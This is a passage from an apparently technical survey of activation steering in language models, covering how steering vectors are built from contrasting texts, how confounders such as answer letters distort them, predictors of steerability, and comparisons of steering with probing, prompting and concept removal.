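where $\mu_l^+$ is the last token's average activation over the texts that express the concept, and $\mu_l^-$ is the same average over the texts that do not. As the model processes a new prompt, the activation $h_l(x_t)$ of each token $x_t$ becomes

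$$h_l'(x_t) = h_l(x_t) + \alpha\, \delta_l,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

One pair of prompts can be enough, as Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed with pairs such as "Love" and "Hate". Suppose a layer has two units, and the activations are $(3, 1)$ for "Love" and $(-1, 0)$ for "Hate". The steering vector is $(4, 1)$. If a token in the user's prompt has the activation $(-2, 2)$ and $\alpha$ is 1.5, steering changes it to

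$$(-2, 2) + 1.5 \times (4, 1) = (4, 3.5).$$

The first unit, which responds to affection, goes from negative to positive. The second unit also rises, because the two words differ in something besides affection.

In the real experiment, the model normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

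Turner and colleagues keep a separate difference for each token position, so their method pairs words by position rather than meaning. Another of their pairs is "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". They pad the shorter prompt at the end, so if each word is one token, the method subtracts "do" from "talk", "not" from "about" and "talk" from "weddings". The difference at "I" is zero because the model has read the same text up to that point. Almost all the other positions compare unrelated words, but the vector still made the model talk about weddings.

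They measured the effect on GPT-2-XL with a simpler contrast, between the word "weddings" and a blank text. At the best layer, over 90% of the steered completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. Vectors for other single-word topics had weaker effects, and the one for "art" did not work well.

### What else differs between the texts

*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual unwanted differences between contrasting texts: length, sentence structure, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. The formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) is a typical example. It contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. The two requests also differ in genre, audience and probably the length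 of the reply, so the formality vector may partly represent email.

Answer format causes trouble when the contrast comes from multiple-choice questions. A common method appends the letter of the answer that shows the trait to one copy of the question and the other letter to the second copy, then records the activations at the letter. Let one unit respond to the trait and another to the letter A. If A always marks the answer with the trait, every pair gives the difference

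$$(1, 1) - (0, 0) = (1, 1),$$

and steering towards the trait also steers towards answering A. If the letters swap places in half of the questions, those pairs give $(1, 0) - (0, 1) = (1, -1)$, and the average over all pairs is $(1, 0)$. This is the same remedy as balancing open mouths across smiling and unsmiling faces, and it again depends on somebody having thought of the confounder.

### Contrasts built from clue words

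Wang and colleagues automatically construct contrasting texts for word choice. Their vectors shift a model from one word to a related one, for example from "treasury" to "bank". Each text is a prompt to guess a word from a list of clues, as in Hangman. The clues for "bank" could be money, finance, teller and account, and those for "treasury" money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues and identical question wording keep the topic the same, so the difference comes from the other clues.

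For each of 15 target words, the method takes candidate related words from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, and GPT-4o selects the suitable ones. GPT-4o then writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pairing of a target word with a related word. The method discards lists that contain either word or a near-synonym, vague clues such as "thing", and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. GPT-4o checks the rest. A linear classifier must also be able to use the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of list. The last step merges near-duplicates, and after all these steps only about 130 of the 500 pairs remain.

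To test the vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers had the model complete sentences that suggested the target word, the related word or something unrelated. GPT-4o scored the shift towards the target from 0 to 2. They also measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less natural text. As a baseline, they used the difference between the model's input vectors for the two words.

| Sentence suggests | Shift, clue lists | Shift, baseline | Perplexity rise, clue lists | Perplexity rise, baseline |
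|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target word | 1.28 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| Related word | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.71 |
| Something unrelated | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.42 |

Without steering, the model completed "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury for safekeeping". The clue-list vector changed this to "bank for safekeeping", while the baseline produced the bank of a river.

The baseline is weak because it uses no context. A comparison on honesty is more informative because it tests the clue lists against a vector from an existing set of multiple-choice contrasts. On prompts where the user makes a leading claim, the clue lists for "honest" against "sycophantic" and two similar words raised the honesty score from 0.39 to 1.54, and the multiple-choice contrasts raised it to 1.24. On reasonable opinions, where disagreeing would be a fault, the score should stay near its unsteered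 value of 0.12. It rose to 0.30 with the clue lists and 0.62 with the multiple-choice contrasts. The clue lists, whose texts are better matched, therefore had a stronger effect and a smaller side effect. However, this comparison used only one model, and people had to choose the contrasting words by hand.

The choice of contrast also changed the direction a lot. Vectors that lead to "bank" from different related words had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Averaging five such vectors for each target raised the score on sentences that suggested the related words from 0.66 to 0.79. The averaged vectors also worked to some extent on related words not used to build them, with a score of 0.59.

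### Predicting when steering fails

Some traits respond well to steering and others hardly at all. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the reason in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector came from 250 pairs, and Braun tested it on 500 other questions. The measure of success was the change in

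$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-),$$

where the logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, $y^+$ is the answer that shows the trait and $y^-$ is the other answer. Even when steering raised $m$ on average, it could lower it on individual questions.

Adding more pairs of the same kind would do little to fix the problem, because for most datasets a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500. Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions when either of two properties of the training pairs was high. The first was agreement, the average cosine between each pair's own difference in activations and the steering vector. The second was the distance between the positive and negative activations along the vector, relative to their spread. These correlations were statistically significant. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single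 straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the trait.

Braun also varied the format of the training texts. Each text contained a question and at least one of three additions: the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. The question alone would have been identical in both sets. The seven formats gave clearly different directions for the same trait, but the vectors steered the model about equally well. Good steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector is the direction of the trait.

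Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search for predictors to six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as the slope of the average $m$ against the steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

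which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the positive and negative sets. The table gives its correlation with steerability across datasets and layers, and the same for agreement.

| Model | Signal-to-noise ratio | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
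| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which corresponds to about 58% of the variance in steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Researchers can compute the ratio before steering because it depends only on the training activations.

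However, pairs can have a high ratio without being well matched. In the multiple-choice example, suppose the other variation within each set has a total variance of 0.5. When A always marks the trait, the vector is $(1, 1)$ and the ratio is $2/(0.5 + 0.5) = 2$. Swapping the letters in half of the questions gives the correct vector, $(1, 0)$, but the letter now varies within each set and adds 0.25 to each variance. The ratio drops to $1/(0.75 + 0.75) \approx 0.67$, and agreement drops from 1 to 0.71. Both measures are higher for the confounded data because a confounder present in every pair affects them in the same way as a strong concept.

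Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the ratio on synthetic activations with a known concept direction, and it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction. But the other features in this simulation were random noise, so none of them systematically accompanied the concept. The result supports the ratio as a check for noisy data, but the simulation didn't test confounding. Their steering tests covered only the choice between two answers, so a vector with a high ratio could still make longer texts less fluent.

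### Good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples. For detection, a method had to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it, some of which used a related word in another sense.

In the steering test, the model had to express the concept while answering ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is also 0, as when a steered model writes only about weddings and ignores the instruction.

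| Method | Detection, AUC (%) | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 92.9 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 93.8 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 94.2 | 0.239 |
| Sparse feature, matched by description | 69.5 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature, chosen for detection | 91.7 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 94.0 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. This fits the earlier distinction between directions that detect a concept and directions that produce it. The results for sparse autoencoder features fit it too. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept raised the AUC from 69.5% to 91.7% but slightly lowered the steering score.

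Sparse features steer poorly partly because of their labels. AxBench used descriptions written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labelled features of Gemma-2-9B with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" gets that tag as its label. Features labelled this way steered about as well as the LoRA on several of the sites, but not as well as prompting.

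The comparison favors the features because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches per site, used common tags and tuned the strength for each feature separately. They show that some sparse features are good steering directions, but not that a good direction can be found for every concept a user asks for. The human tags are also imperfect, since a post on applying for a PhD may discuss Europe without having the Europe tag.

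Prompting still has the advantage over steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics and other abilities. No method that edits activations made the models express the concepts more strongly than prompting did without also doing more damage. Steering lets the user adjust its strength continuously, and at high strengths some methods made the models express the concept more than prompting did, but the damage generally grew with the effect.

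### Removing a concept

Removal is a harder test than steering. Researchers compared the two on Llama-2-7B-chat with the Utility dataset, which contains pairs of short scenarios labeled by which is more pleasant. In one pair, somebody forgets a protective mask when visiting a nursing home in one scenario and a pet store in the other. A logistic regression direction picked the more pleasant scenario about 83% of the time. A direction from the single pair "Love" and "Hate" did so about 78% of the time with no training data, and random directions around 60%. In later layers, the logistic regression direction steered the model's writing worse than the other directions.

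They then projected each direction out of the activations and trained a new classifier on separate data to see whether it could still recover the label. After they removed the logistic regression direction or the "Love" minus "Hate" direction, the new classifier did as well as if they had removed nothing. Removing the difference of means worked much better, about as well as a specialised erasure method.

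Geometry explains why a direction can pass one test and fail the other. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the class means, with length one, and let $v$ be an estimated direction at 60 degrees to it. A step along $v$ moves the activations half a step along $\delta$, so doubling the strength makes up for the error, at the price of more side effects. But projecting out $v$ leaves

$$\lVert \delta - (v \cdot \delta)\, v \rVert = \sin 60^\circ \approx 0.87$$

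of the difference in place, and no change of strength can help. If $v$ equals $\delta$, the projection makes the two class means identical, and then no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess on that data.

### Contrasts written by language models

A language model can write contrasting texts for thousands of concepts at almost no cost. Wu and colleagues paid under \$0.00006 per example, about a thousandth of the six cents that workers received for each description of a generator's directions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write 64 pairs of passages for each of 58 concepts. They used the resulting vectors to test a system that describes a model's activations in words. They added a known vector to the activations of Qwen3-8B so that they had a right answer to compare the descriptions with.

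A 2025 method finds persona vectors, which are directions for personality traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to 240 traits, such as "speculative" and "dramatic". For each trait, a strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study answers questions under each prompt, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait. The method drops traits with too few clear contrasts. For each remaining trait, it subtracts the average activations of the discouraged answers from those of the encouraged answers to get the vector.

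*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a small version of this method for traits such as empathy. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of prompts and 40 questions, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used to generate 400 answers. The method kept only answers that scored above 50 for prompts that encouraged the trait, and below 50 for prompts that discouraged it.

The model that writes the texts can also introduce errors. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote those without it. The difference of means therefore includes any differences between GPT-4o-mini's prose and Gemma's. The topics also differed, because the two sets answered different instructions. Yang and colleagues avoided both problems by having DeepSeek-V3.2 write two responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Even with this better data, steering worked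 less well than prompting, so badly matched texts cannot be the only reason steering is weaker.

Word choice can also distinguish the texts. In AxBench, a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, detected concepts with an AUC of 91.4%. Much of this performance may be legitimate, since texts about baseball contain the word "baseball". But Wu and colleagues note that such a classifier also exploits statistical biases in model-written text, and a steering vector can pick up the same biases.

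Style is less of a problem in the persona recipe, because the model under study writes both sets of answers. The weak point is the definition of the trait. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the description of each trait, the five pairs of prompts and the scoring guide, and a Qwen model then scored the answers. Using a judge from another developer, as *Neural Transparency* also does, reduces the risk that a model will score its own work too highly. But if Sonnet wrongly counts asking follow-up questions as part of being "empathetic", the scoring guide can repeat the mistake, and the Qwen judge will then keep the answers that contain it. In AutoLexSteer, GPT-4o wrote the clues, checked them, wrote the test sentences and scored the results, but Wang and colleagues compared 200 of its scores with human ratings and found an agreement of 0.87.

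Repeating the procedure reveals only some of these errors. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) chose 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", and had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts with each concept and 5,000 without it. They drew 1,000 random subsets per concept, fitted a classifier to each, and used the spread of the resulting vectors to describe the concept as a distribution of directions. The spread shows how much a vector depends on the sample of texts, but it cannot show a bias that all 10,000 texts share.

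Changing the model that writes the prompts is a better check. *PERSONA* (2026) compares trait vectors for Llama-3-8B made from several models' prompts, and finds that prompts from larger models give slightly better scores on a personality test. The comparison would be more useful if it included the angles between the vectors, because Braun's vectors from different formats performed similarly but pointed in different directions.

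Researchers can also test what each vector does. Bazzani and Mossing dropped the concept "xylophones" because its vector did not make Qwen3-8B talk about xylophones. This check does not detect vectors that also change other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) is stricter, accepting a set of prompts only if steering changes the intended behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as any other behaviour on its list. It uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, all in one shared template. A vector for formality that also makes answers longer would fail this test only if length were on the list.
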